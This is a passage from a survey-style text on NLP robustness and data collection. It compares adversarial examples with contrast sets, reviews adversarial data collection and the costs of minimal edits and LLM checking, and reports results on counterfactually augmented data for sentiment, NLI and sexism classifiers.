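Adversarial examples and contrast sets both come from small edits, but they test for different faults. An adversarial example is edited to change a model's answer while the gold label stays the same. Edits in a contrast set usually change the gold label, to test whether the model's answer changes to match. Gardner and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

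### Two kinds of edit, two kinds of error

Suppose a classifier correctly labels this review as negative: "The premise is promising, but the film fails to connect with the audience." An edit may or may not change the gold label, and the classifier may or may not change its answer, which gives four cases:

| | Classifier still answers "negative" | Classifier now answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label still negative | "… but the movie fails to connect with the audience" (correct) | "… but the film never connects with the audience" (error: oversensitive) |
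| Gold label now positive | "… and the film never fails to connect with the audience" (error: insensitive) | "… and the film connects deeply with the audience" (correct) |

A search for adversarial examples can reveal only the error in the top row, while a contrast set whose edits all change the label can reveal only the error in the bottom row. A model can make both errors for the same reason. For example, a model that followed the rule "negative if the review contains 'fails'" would give all four answers in the table.

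Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the name for an error can also depend on the starting point. The classifier's error on the "never fails" review shows insensitivity when the review is compared with the original complaint. The same error shows oversensitivity when the comparison is with the "connects deeply" review, which the classifier gets right, because those two reviews have the same label but the classifier gives them different answers.

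*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) has a similar case. Its edits add a sentence that shares words with the question but doesn't answer it. The gold answer stays the same and the model's answer changes, which would put these edits in the top row. But the paper calls the fault "overstability", because the model treats the added sentence as if it answered the question.

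### Why resistance to small edits can make a model insensitive

Research on adversarial examples began mainly with images, where a change too faint to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that image classifiers also have the opposite fault, giving the same answer when the content of the image changes. They built a classifier whose calculations can be run backwards to reconstruct an image from the network's final values. Only a thousand of these values affect the answer. The researchers combined the thousand values from one image with the remaining values from another. The reconstructed picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They found the same weakness in a conventional network. They attribute it partly to standard training, which rewards a model for predicting the label but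 not for using every feature that matters.

Making a model less sensitive to edits that preserve the correct label can make it worse at detecting edits that change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a classifier that always gives the same answer. No edit can change its answer, so it has no adversarial examples of the usual kind, but it misses every edit that changes the correct label.

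The same problem affects less extreme models. A common defence against adversarial examples is to train a model to give the same answer to every input within a fixed distance ε of each training example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why no choice of ε works if the distance doesn't match the meaning of the inputs. For the review "I loved this film", for example, the distance could be the number of changed words.

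1. The nearest review with a different label is "I hated this film", at distance 1.
2. Some reviews with the same label are further away. "We adored that movie" is at distance 4.
3. If ε is less than 1, the training does nothing to protect "We adored that movie", and the model may get it wrong. That would be oversensitivity.
4. If ε is 1 or more, the training requires the same answer for "I hated this film" as for the original. A model that complies is insensitive.

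A better measure of distance would avoid the dilemma if every input with the same label as the original were closer to it than any input with a different label. But finding such a measure is as hard as the task itself, because anyone who had one could always label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The trade-off comes from using a fixed distance as a substitute for meaning, so the argument does not show that every model must have one of the two faults. A careful human reader classifies all three reviews correctly.

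### The trade-off in digits and sentences

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They altered digits until people read them as different ones, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier had been mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any changes of this size. On 100 digits altered by a program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human label only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, the match rate was 12%. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy is based on the original label, even when people now read the digit differently.

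On digits that a program had altered and people now read differently, an ordinary network's labels matched the new human readings 51% of the time, compared with 8 to 27% for five networks designed to resist small changes. Even models trained to ignore changes of less than 0.1 were less sensitive to the alterations than the ordinary network. This does not follow from the geometric argument alone, because the alterations were well over 0.1.

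The insensitive models still do well on the normal test set because it contains no such borderline digits. They can rely on features that small changes barely affect but that don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. An i.i.d. test set hides this shortcut just as it hides annotation artifacts.

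Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in natural language inference. They trained models on MultiNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then attacked them with synonym and antonym edits. A synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes, and an antonym attack succeeds if it doesn't. The table gives the attacks' success rates against RoBERTa. Lower rates are better.

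| Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| With synonym replacement | 10% | 67% |
| With both kinds of edit | 28% | 33% |

The last row shows their own method, which trains the model to represent synonym edits as similar to the original and antonym edits as different. It reduced both faults compared with ordinary training, but lost most of the protection against synonym attacks.

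These rates are approximate because nobody checked the gold label of every edit. One synonym replacement produced the ungrammatical sentence "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". Also, an antonym doesn't always change the label. For example, replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out" still leaves a recommendation to go out.

### Writing items to fool a model

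An edited review may be an adversarial example for one classifier and not for another, so finding adversarial examples requires a model. Contrast sets don't require one, and Gardner and colleagues edited theirs without a model so that the items wouldn't reflect one model's quirks. Other researchers use adversarial data collection, in which people write test items meant to make a model fail.

The best-known result is ANLI, the dataset described in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). A crowd worker saw a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then checked the labels of the items that fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and repeated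 the process. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third, which used more varied passages.

Nie and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks quickly become too easy, but this process can continue as models improve. The new items were also efficient training data. When these items replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data, RoBERTa's scores on ANLI rose sharply and its scores on the two older datasets hardly changed.

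Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models in the later rounds, picking one at random for each attempt, to avoid the quirks of a single model. This only partly solved the problem, because the models were all versions of RoBERTa. On the second round's test items, that round's RoBERTa model scored 19.3%, while a BERT model with similar training data scored 32.6%, which is about chance. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa was about four points better than BERT. A model can therefore score below a weaker one on a test built from its own errors.

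New artifacts also appeared. After training on all the data, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on the second round, close to the 48.9% of a model that also saw the passages.

### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial collection produces better training data. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same Wikipedia passages. Each worker earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

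The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions about each passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of the same workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on each set gave exactly the right answer on four tests from other sources.

| Training questions | Written to fool RoBERTa | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
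|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| Random sample from the same workers | 21.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 66.4% | 44.0% | 24.4% |

Adversarial training data helped on adversarial tests, including DROP, whose question writers also had to fool a model. On other tests, it usually did worse than ordinary questions. A random sample of the questions written to fool BERT generally worked better as training data than only those that succeeded. Combining each set with existing training data reduced the disadvantage of adversarial data but did not always remove it.

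One likely reason is that workers learned to avoid the kinds of questions the model answered well. Among 1,130 questions from each group, 148 of the ordinary ones were "when" questions, compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The experiment confirms that a model's presence changes what people write, though it doesn't directly test Gardner and colleagues' advice about test sets because it concerned training data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit instead, which would bring adversarial collection closer to contrast sets.

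### Why automatic text attacks looked so successful

Programs can also generate adversarial examples by replacing words or letters until a model's answer changes. The usual measure counts every changed answer as a successful attack. Gupta and colleagues, whose study also covered contrast sets, found that this greatly overstates how often the attacks work. Many of the edits changed the gold label, so the new answer may have been correct. These cases belong in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, but the measure counts them in the top row.

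Many of the remaining edits were so unnatural that a simple classifier could recognise them as attacks. This second criticism is weaker when applied to language understanding, because recognising that a text is strange doesn't help a model interpret it. Gupta and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to decide whether labels had changed, and estimated that it was wrong 10 to 20% of the time.

### Good and bad stability in large language models

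Large language models can still be oversensitive. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), writing numbers in a different format changed 63.1% of the answers from Mistral-7B, a small model. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites evidence that rewording the instructions can change which of two models ranks higher.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for both faults in the same models. They took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and edited each one up to ten times in a row by deleting parts of the text, swapping a decisive word (such as "max" for "min"), or replacing a common word with obscure jargon. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 11,853 programs for the edited problems. The researchers ran each program on the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant the model had probably ignored the edit and solved the original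 problem. They also repeated the edits after replacing the function's descriptive name with a neutral one.

| Edit | Passed original tests, name kept | Passed original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped word | 46% | 34% |

Models failed 8 to 15% of the problems even before any edits, so deletion made almost no difference while the name remained. Ismailov and Asanova say that 90% of the text was gone by the end, but they also describe removing a tenth of the remaining text at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. Whether this stability is good is debatable. A model that fills in missing details may be helpful, but if too little of the problem remains, there is no correct answer and the model should ask for clarification.

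Ignoring a swapped word is more clearly a fault. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models often reproduce a familiar solution instead of reading the altered problem, and the lower pass rates when the name was hidden support this. Models that reason before answering did no better, though they were tested only with the name hidden. In that setting, they passed the original tests slightly more often than the other models after jargon edits and about as often after swaps.

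Some of the 54% of programs that failed the original tests after a swap may also have failed to solve the new problem. The figure averages over as many as ten successive swaps. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models tested, chose the swaps, and some of them may not have changed the correct output. Distinguishing these cases would require new tests for each altered problem, which Ismailov and Asanova recommend for future studies.

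## What minimal edits cost compared with new examples

Edits mainly require human time, which could also go into writing new examples. Anyone building a training set therefore needs to know how long an edit takes compared with writing a new example. This comparison matters much less for test sets.

### Edits written by hand

Most of the expert edits by Gardner and colleagues took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits. The table shows the hours they recorded for seven of their ten benchmarks, including time spent checking the edits.

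| Benchmark | Edited items | Hours | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |
| ROPES | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| MATRES | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
| Quoref | 700 | 35 | 3.0 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 12 | 1.1 |
| DROP | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |

Film reviews probably took longest because an editor has to read the whole text and reverse every opinion in it. For NLVR2, changing a sentence took about 30 seconds and replacing a photograph about two minutes. Edits for the parser took up to 15 minutes each because the editor had to find a sentence that allowed the change, think of natural wording and redo the grammatical annotation. All ten benchmarks took roughly 300 hours in total, or about three minutes per edited item.

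In pilot studies, the crowd workers hired by Kaushik and colleagues spent about 5 minutes revising each review and 4 minutes revising each NLI sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision, or $7.80 an hour for a five-minute task, which is just above the US federal minimum wage. They earned $0.15 for checking the label of an NLI pair. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or about $0.94 for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final datasets. The total includes revisions that the researchers paid for but left out, such as the second version of each review.

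### The cost ratio

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, proposed editing existing questions as a cheaper way to build training sets. Crowd workers expanded 4,064 seed questions from BoolQ into a collection of 17,323. Each worker saw a question with its passage and answer, and had to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most four words in the question. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of Da Vinci's Demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of Da Vinci's Demons?" (yes). Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers discarded any that the workers disagreed on or that the passage didn't answer.

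The cost ratio *r* is the price of an edited question divided by the price of a new one. If a new question costs 1 unit, a cluster of *c* questions (a seed and its *c* − 1 edits) costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. A budget *b* therefore buys *C* clusters, where

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, the number of questions depends on *r* as follows:

| Cost ratio | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
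|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | 3,015 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without edits, the same budget buys 1,500 questions regardless of the ratio. These figures are idealized, because half of the real clusters had three questions or fewer.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets of equal cost, some with edits and some without. They tested it on BoolQ, on the expert-edited BoolQ questions of Gardner and colleagues, and on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset. Training on edits helped when *r*, the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question, was 0.6 or less. At 0.33, it raised accuracy by about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC. At 0.6, the paper's summary gives gains of 9% and 4.5%, but the caption of the relevant graph gives 3 to 5%.

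At a ratio of 1, the edited sets roughly matched the others. In a separate experiment with 3,700 questions, using clusters of up to four related questions instead of unrelated ones made no difference on two of the three tests. An edit was therefore about as useful as a new question, and edits helped mainly by making more questions affordable.

The results are more mixed when RoBERTa trains on each full dataset. The original BoolQ and the edited collection have about the same number of training questions, and the last row combines them. Each cell gives accuracy.

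| Training questions | BoolQ | Crowd edits | Expert edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited collection | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

Training on the edited collection improved results on the kind of edits the crowd workers made and on MultiRC, but not on the experts' edits, and it lowered the score on ordinary BoolQ questions by 7.5 points. Adding the collection to the original data avoided almost all of that loss.

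The cost argument for minimal edits also depends on an assumed price. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question but did not know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed $0.60 for a new one, which gives the ratio of 0.33. BoolQ's questions came from people's Google searches, so nobody had paid for the writing. The ratio stays at or below 0.6 only if a new question costs at least $0.33. In the 2021 experiment on adversarial question writing, workers earned $0.15 per question before bonuses. At that price the ratio would be 1.33, although the $0.15 leaves out the cost of checking.

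Workers also kept changing a question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, though the model did not have to answer wrongly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing questions that were hard for RoBERTa, the same kind of model the researchers then trained.

### Is editing faster than writing?

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found that editing existing text saved no time over writing from scratch. Their professional annotators read a premise and produced three hypotheses, one for each NLI label. In the standard version they wrote each hypothesis from scratch, and in two others they edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Every version took three to four minutes per premise, although the researchers had expected editing to be faster.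 The annotators did the standard version first, so practice should have made the editing versions faster, if anything.

This task differed slightly from the one Kaushik and colleagues had set, because the annotators did not start from a finished example with a label to reverse, and they could delete the supplied text. But the result suggests that annotators spend most of their time thinking of a sentence that fits the label, which they still have to do when editing.

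For NLI, editing may even be slower than writing new examples. Bowman's annotators needed little more than a minute per new hypothesis, while the crowd workers of Kaushik and colleagues needed 4 minutes per revised sentence. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) puts the time per revision in Kaushik's study at about 2 minutes, possibly because each task included two revisions. Even 2 minutes is longer than Bowman's annotators took to write a new hypothesis, though the two groups of workers differed in experience.

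Editing's one advantage at the same price was that it produced data with fewer artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 57.9% on the standard data but only 40.4% on hypotheses written by editing the premise.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the timing result to argue against paying crowd workers for edited training data. In their tests, models trained on edited data did no better on another dataset than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They concluded that if edits also take as long to produce as new examples, edits have "no obvious value" for training. They still recommended edits for test sets.

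### Test sets are a different purchase

The time an edit takes compared with a new example matters for training data, because a new example can replace an edit. New examples can't replace edits in a test set, because examples from the same source would share its artifacts. Only the total time needed for the edits matters there, and Gardner and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 edits take roughly one person-week.

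Smaller sets can be enough if the fault is large. Editing 150 sentences for the parser took 25 to 38 hours, and this measured its very low consistency to within about six points. Training sets are much bigger. At three minutes per edit, writing one edit for each of SNLI's 570,152 pairs would take about 28,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

### Model-written edits and human checks

Language models have made edits much cheaper to write. Wu and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-2 write the edits and asked crowd workers only to label them. The median label took 10 seconds. After the researchers discarded careless workers' labels and clumsy sentences, each usable NLI edit took about 36 seconds of work, or 10 cents at the workers' rate of pay.

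The saving was smaller for contrast sets, because the researchers filtered out the 40 to 63% of edits, depending on the task, that left the label unchanged. At 36 seconds per edit, that comes to 60 to 100 seconds for each edit that changed the label. The fastest experts took about as long, though their time costs more.

By 2026, a language model could write minimal edits for about 4 cents per pair. *Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to edit the computer code behind charts so that the answer to a question changed, for example by lowering one bar below another, and obtained 10,428 usable pairs for $427. People inspected only 100 of the pairs and approved 98. An error rate of around 2% is probably tolerable in training data, but it is more serious in a test set, because a model that answers a faulty item correctly is marked wrong.

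Other model-written data cost even less. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports 29,000 counterfactual examples for $77.83, about a quarter of a cent each. These were not minimal edits, though. For most of them, GPT-4o made up a false answer and then wrote a passage to support it. A fresh GPT-4o session checked the examples.

Human checks cost far more than this:

- In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label for a TikTok comment cost $0.083, while one from GPT-5.2 cost $0.001.
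- *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a price of £0.41 (about $0.55) for an example labeled by three crowd workers. It estimates $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, so the most expensive models save much less.
- *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a price of $40.98 per 100 examples, which rose to $93.33 per 100 usable ones because the researchers also had to pay the workers whose answers they discarded.

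These studies report the costs of writing and checking separately and for different tasks, so the combined cost can only be estimated. At the first two prices, a 4-cent edit with three human labels would cost between $0.29 and $0.59, with the labels making up more than four-fifths of the total. Hand-written revisions cost $0.94 each in 2019, so models have cut the cost of a fully checked edit by perhaps a third to two-thirds, much less than they have cut the cost of writing one.

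The same pattern appears when models draft annotations instead of edits. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), using model drafts cut the time for 64 transcripts from an estimated 69 hours to 24, and people spent about 21 of those hours checking. But the paper also gives an average of 3 minutes per file, which would total only about 3 hours.

### Can a model do the checking?

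Replacing the human checkers with a model would remove most of the remaining cost. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using grammatical minimal pairs with individual judgments from many people, including 348 English pairs from BLiMP. They counted a label as unsupported if at most half of the human judges chose the sentence meant to be acceptable. One pair with an unsupported label was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", which split the judges evenly.

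Three language models chose the better sentence in each pair. On the English pairs, they agreed with the human majority 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet each model caught only 9 to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%. Only 19 of the 348 labels were unsupported, so a checker that approved every pair would be right about 95% of the time, and the detection rates are rough estimates. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models came closer to a single person's detection rate, catching 38 to 46% against 50%.

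Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more unsupported labels but also rejected many good pairs, especially ones that were hard for other models. Tang and Qu used the ratings from Gemini 3.8 Flash as their main filter and tested ten small open models on the English and French pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had rejected than on those it had accepted. In a repeat of the test in Dutch, the gap was 13.4 points. The checker and the tested models evidently have trouble with many of the same sentences.

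Deleting every pair Gemini rejected raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random had no effect. The models' ranking hardly changed, but a benchmark checked this way would overstate the competence of all ten.

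## First tests of training on counterfactual data, 2019 to 2021

Edited examples are worth collecting as training data only if what models learn from them carries over to text from other sources. Early tests of counterfactually augmented data (CAD), which combines original examples with their edited versions, had mixed results. Training on CAD made classifiers of film reviews, sexism and hate speech more accurate on out-of-distribution data, but in natural language inference it did no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples.

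### Film-review classifiers on other kinds of text

The best results for CAD come from the film reviews that crowd workers revised in 2019. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on about 3,400 reviews, which were either all originals or half originals and half revisions. They tested the classifiers on tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, gift cards and software. Each cell gives accuracy after training on CAD, then after training on originals only.

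| Test data | Linear model | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.1% / 74.7% | 82.6% / 66.9% | 82.7% / 65.9% | 78.4% / 79.1% | 85.1% / 80.0% |
| Twitter | 66.5% / 61.2% | 73.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 55.3% | 70.0% / 69.5% | 82.9% / 79.3% |
| Yelp | 87.6% / 81.8% | 89.6% / 77.5% | 86.2% / 78.0% | 87.2% / 82.0% | 89.4% / 85.3% |

Training on CAD gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo, an LSTM-based pre-trained model, on Amazon reviews. Both training sets were the same size, so the gains don't come from having more data. BERT lost 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews and gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on the other sources.

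The test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier could gain or lose accuracy by predicting one label more often. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison on balanced test sets, without ELMo and with a slightly different Bi-LSTM. Training on CAD gave higher accuracy in all 12 cases, by 1.7 to 10.2 points, but many individual gains differed greatly from those in the original comparison. Naive Bayes gained 4.3 points on Amazon reviews instead of 15.7, while BERT gained 10.2 points on tweets instead of 3.6.

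### A linear model of why the edits help

The 2020 paper also proposes an explanation, using a model in which every relation is a straight line. Let *x*₁ be a causal feature such as the opinion a review expresses, *x*₂ a spurious feature such as genre, and *y* the label, treated as a number. A hidden factor *z*, perhaps the film's budget, affects both features:

*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁

*x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂

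*y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

The *u* terms are independent random variation. A linear regression that predicts *y* from both features gives *x*₁ the weight *a* and *x*₂ the weight zero, because *x*₂ is correlated with the label but adds no information about it once *x*₁ is known.

This changes if the regression sees only a noisy version of *x*₁. Genre then helps, because it carries information about *z* and therefore about the true value of *x*₁. If *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z* and the *u* terms all equal 1, and the noise has variance *s*, the general formulas reduce to

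weight on *x*₁ = 3 ÷ (3 + 2*s*)

weight on *x*₂ = *s* ÷ (3 + 2*s*)

| Noise variance *s* | Weight on causal feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a model trained on limited data represents the words of a review imperfectly, which has an effect similar to noise, although the words themselves are not noisy in this sense.

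An editor who reverses a review's verdict changes *x*₁ but leaves *z* and *x*₂ alone. Each value of *x*₂ then occurs with both labels in the combined data, so *x*₂ no longer correlates with *x*₁ or *y*, and its weight is zero however large *s* is. This expresses in algebra the earlier argument about why "horror" loses its weight.

In a second version of the model, the label causes the feature, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words. The regression then gives *x*₂ some weight even without noise, because the words don't fully reveal the opinion. Editing still removes the link between *x*₂ and the label, because the editor in effect writes the review the same person would have written with the opposite opinion.

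Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and admit that real text is much messier. The model also has only one causal feature, so it can't represent an edit that changes some of the relevant words and misses others.

### Replacing words with noise

The model predicts that if the words editors changed correspond to the causal feature, replacing them with random words should push a classifier towards spurious features and lower its accuracy most on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should make the classifier rely more on the causal feature, so its accuracy should fall less on other sources than on film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues tested both kinds of replacement on the 1,707 original training reviews, in steps of 10% of the words. The table gives accuracy after they had replaced all of the edited words or all of the unedited words.

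| Training reviews | Linear, film reviews | Linear, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Edited words replaced | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| Unedited words replaced | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. Most of each review is unedited text, yet turning all of it into random words slightly improved accuracy on Yelp. Without the edited words, the classifier was still right about 76.7% of film reviews but only 17.1% of their revisions. It must have been using words that stay the same when the verdict flips, as the genre classifier did. (The paper gives 80.0% elsewhere for the same classifier on film reviews, so the 87.8% probably comes from a different sample.)

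The prediction worked less well for BERT. On Yelp, noise in the edited words lowered accuracy more than noise in the unedited words did. On tweets, replacing the unedited words lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.7 points, slightly more than the 16.1 it lost on film reviews. Smaller amounts of noise did less harm, and with 30% of the unedited words replaced, BERT did slightly better on Amazon and Yelp than it did without noise. BERT uses word order and grammar, which random words disrupt, so heavy noise may be a poor way to test it.

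A similar experiment on SNLI used words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for the label. Replacing these words in SNLI lowered BERT's accuracy on one half of the MultiNLI validation data from 75.6% to 53.3%, which is close to chance because the experiment left out neutral pairs. Replacing the other words lowered it to 70.8%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers selected pairs with at least ten highlighted words, many of which had few other words to replace.

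Human judgment seemed to matter in choosing the words. The researchers repeated the film-review test with words that a neural network had weighted heavily when classifying the reviews. The linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp was 75.9% after they replaced those words and 74.4% after they replaced the rest, so this automatic selection did not separate causal words from spurious ones.

### Human edits and automatic style transfer

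Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether programs could replace the human editors. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a sentence to change its sentiment while keeping its content, and combined the output with the original reviews. Human-made CAD gave higher accuracy in all 48 comparisons, which covered four classifiers and three test sources. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% accuracy when trained on human-made CAD, compared with 61.8 to 78.4% when trained on the data from the programs.

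The paper says that training on the programs' output "often" gave better results than training on the same number of original reviews, but its results show this in only 8 of 48 cases. The programs processed each review one sentence at a time and cut long sentences short, and some probably failed to reverse the sentiment. BERT classified 37.9% of original reviews correctly after training only on one program's output, compared with 80.4% after training only on human revisions. The experiment therefore shows that poor edits don't help, but leaves open whether the edits must come from people.

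### The equal-size test in natural language inference

The 2019 experiments had tested NLI models only on SNLI and its revisions. Huang and colleagues carried out the missing test on another source. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 8,300 examples of CAD, made up of about 1,700 seed examples from SNLI and their revisions
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples
- the seed examples alone

For each round of training, the researchers ran RoBERTa 20 times with different settings, and they drew five different samples of ordinary examples. The main test was MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text instead of photo captions.

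The median model trained on CAD beat the median model trained on the seeds, but it was no better than the median model trained on ordinary examples. Most of the benefit of adding the revisions may therefore have come from having more text. Huang and colleagues counted 21,500 distinct four-word sequences in the seeds, 42,500 in the CAD and 60,200 in the ordinary examples. Revisions repeat much of their seed, so they add less variety than new examples do. The counts are consistent with the seeds' weaker results, but they don't explain why CAD matched the ordinary examples, which had many more distinct sequences. Perhaps the contrasts between related examples made up for the lost variety.

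Huang and colleagues also used two collections of diagnostic items, which test particular abilities or weaknesses. CAD and ordinary data again gave similar results in most categories. The main exception was a set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This does not change the gold label, but it misleads models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On these items, models trained on CAD did worse than models trained on ordinary examples, and even worse than models trained on the seeds alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened an association between negation and contradiction that the seeds already contained, which fits the crowd workers' habit of inserting "no" to create contradictions.

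### Sexism and hate speech

The results on harmful language were closer to those on film reviews. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the original training data with revisions and kept the total size the same. They measured macro F1, which is the average of the two labels' F1 scores and runs from 0 to 1. A label's F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Each cell gives the score with CAD, then with originals only.

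| Task | BERT, same source | BERT, other source | Linear, same source | Linear, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| Sexism | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.49 |

Training on CAD raised every score on data from the other source and lowered every score on data from the same source. The losses were sometimes larger than the gains. The linear hate speech classifier, for example, lost 0.20 on the same source and gained 0.08 on the other. When a program replaced words with synonyms, BERT trained on CAD was slightly more stable on sentiment and sexism but less stable on hate speech, where its score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.02 without CAD.

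The sexism data came from *Call me sexist, but* (2020), for which crowd workers had edited sexist messages to make them harmless, but never the reverse. One edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". According to Sen and colleagues, 79% of the sexism edits added or removed a gendered word. Because "females" disappears from the revised version, the word becomes a stronger sign of sexism. The edits to film reviews had a balancing effect instead, because words such as "horror" stayed in both versions.

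The weights of a linear classifier in *Call me sexist, but* show both effects. With edits in the training data, "Kat", the name of a television host, was no longer among the strongest signs of a harmless tweet, so this artifact had less influence. But the weight of "girl" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.94 to 3.28, and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80.

Sen and colleagues had counted gendered words as genuine features of sexism, but warned that models relying on them could flag harmless posts. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using posts that mention gender or identity. Training on CAD reduced the share of sexist posts that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%. The average of the two error rates fell only from 40% to 35%, so much of the change came from BERT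 flagging more posts of both kinds. For hate speech, false alarms rose from 36% to 43%.

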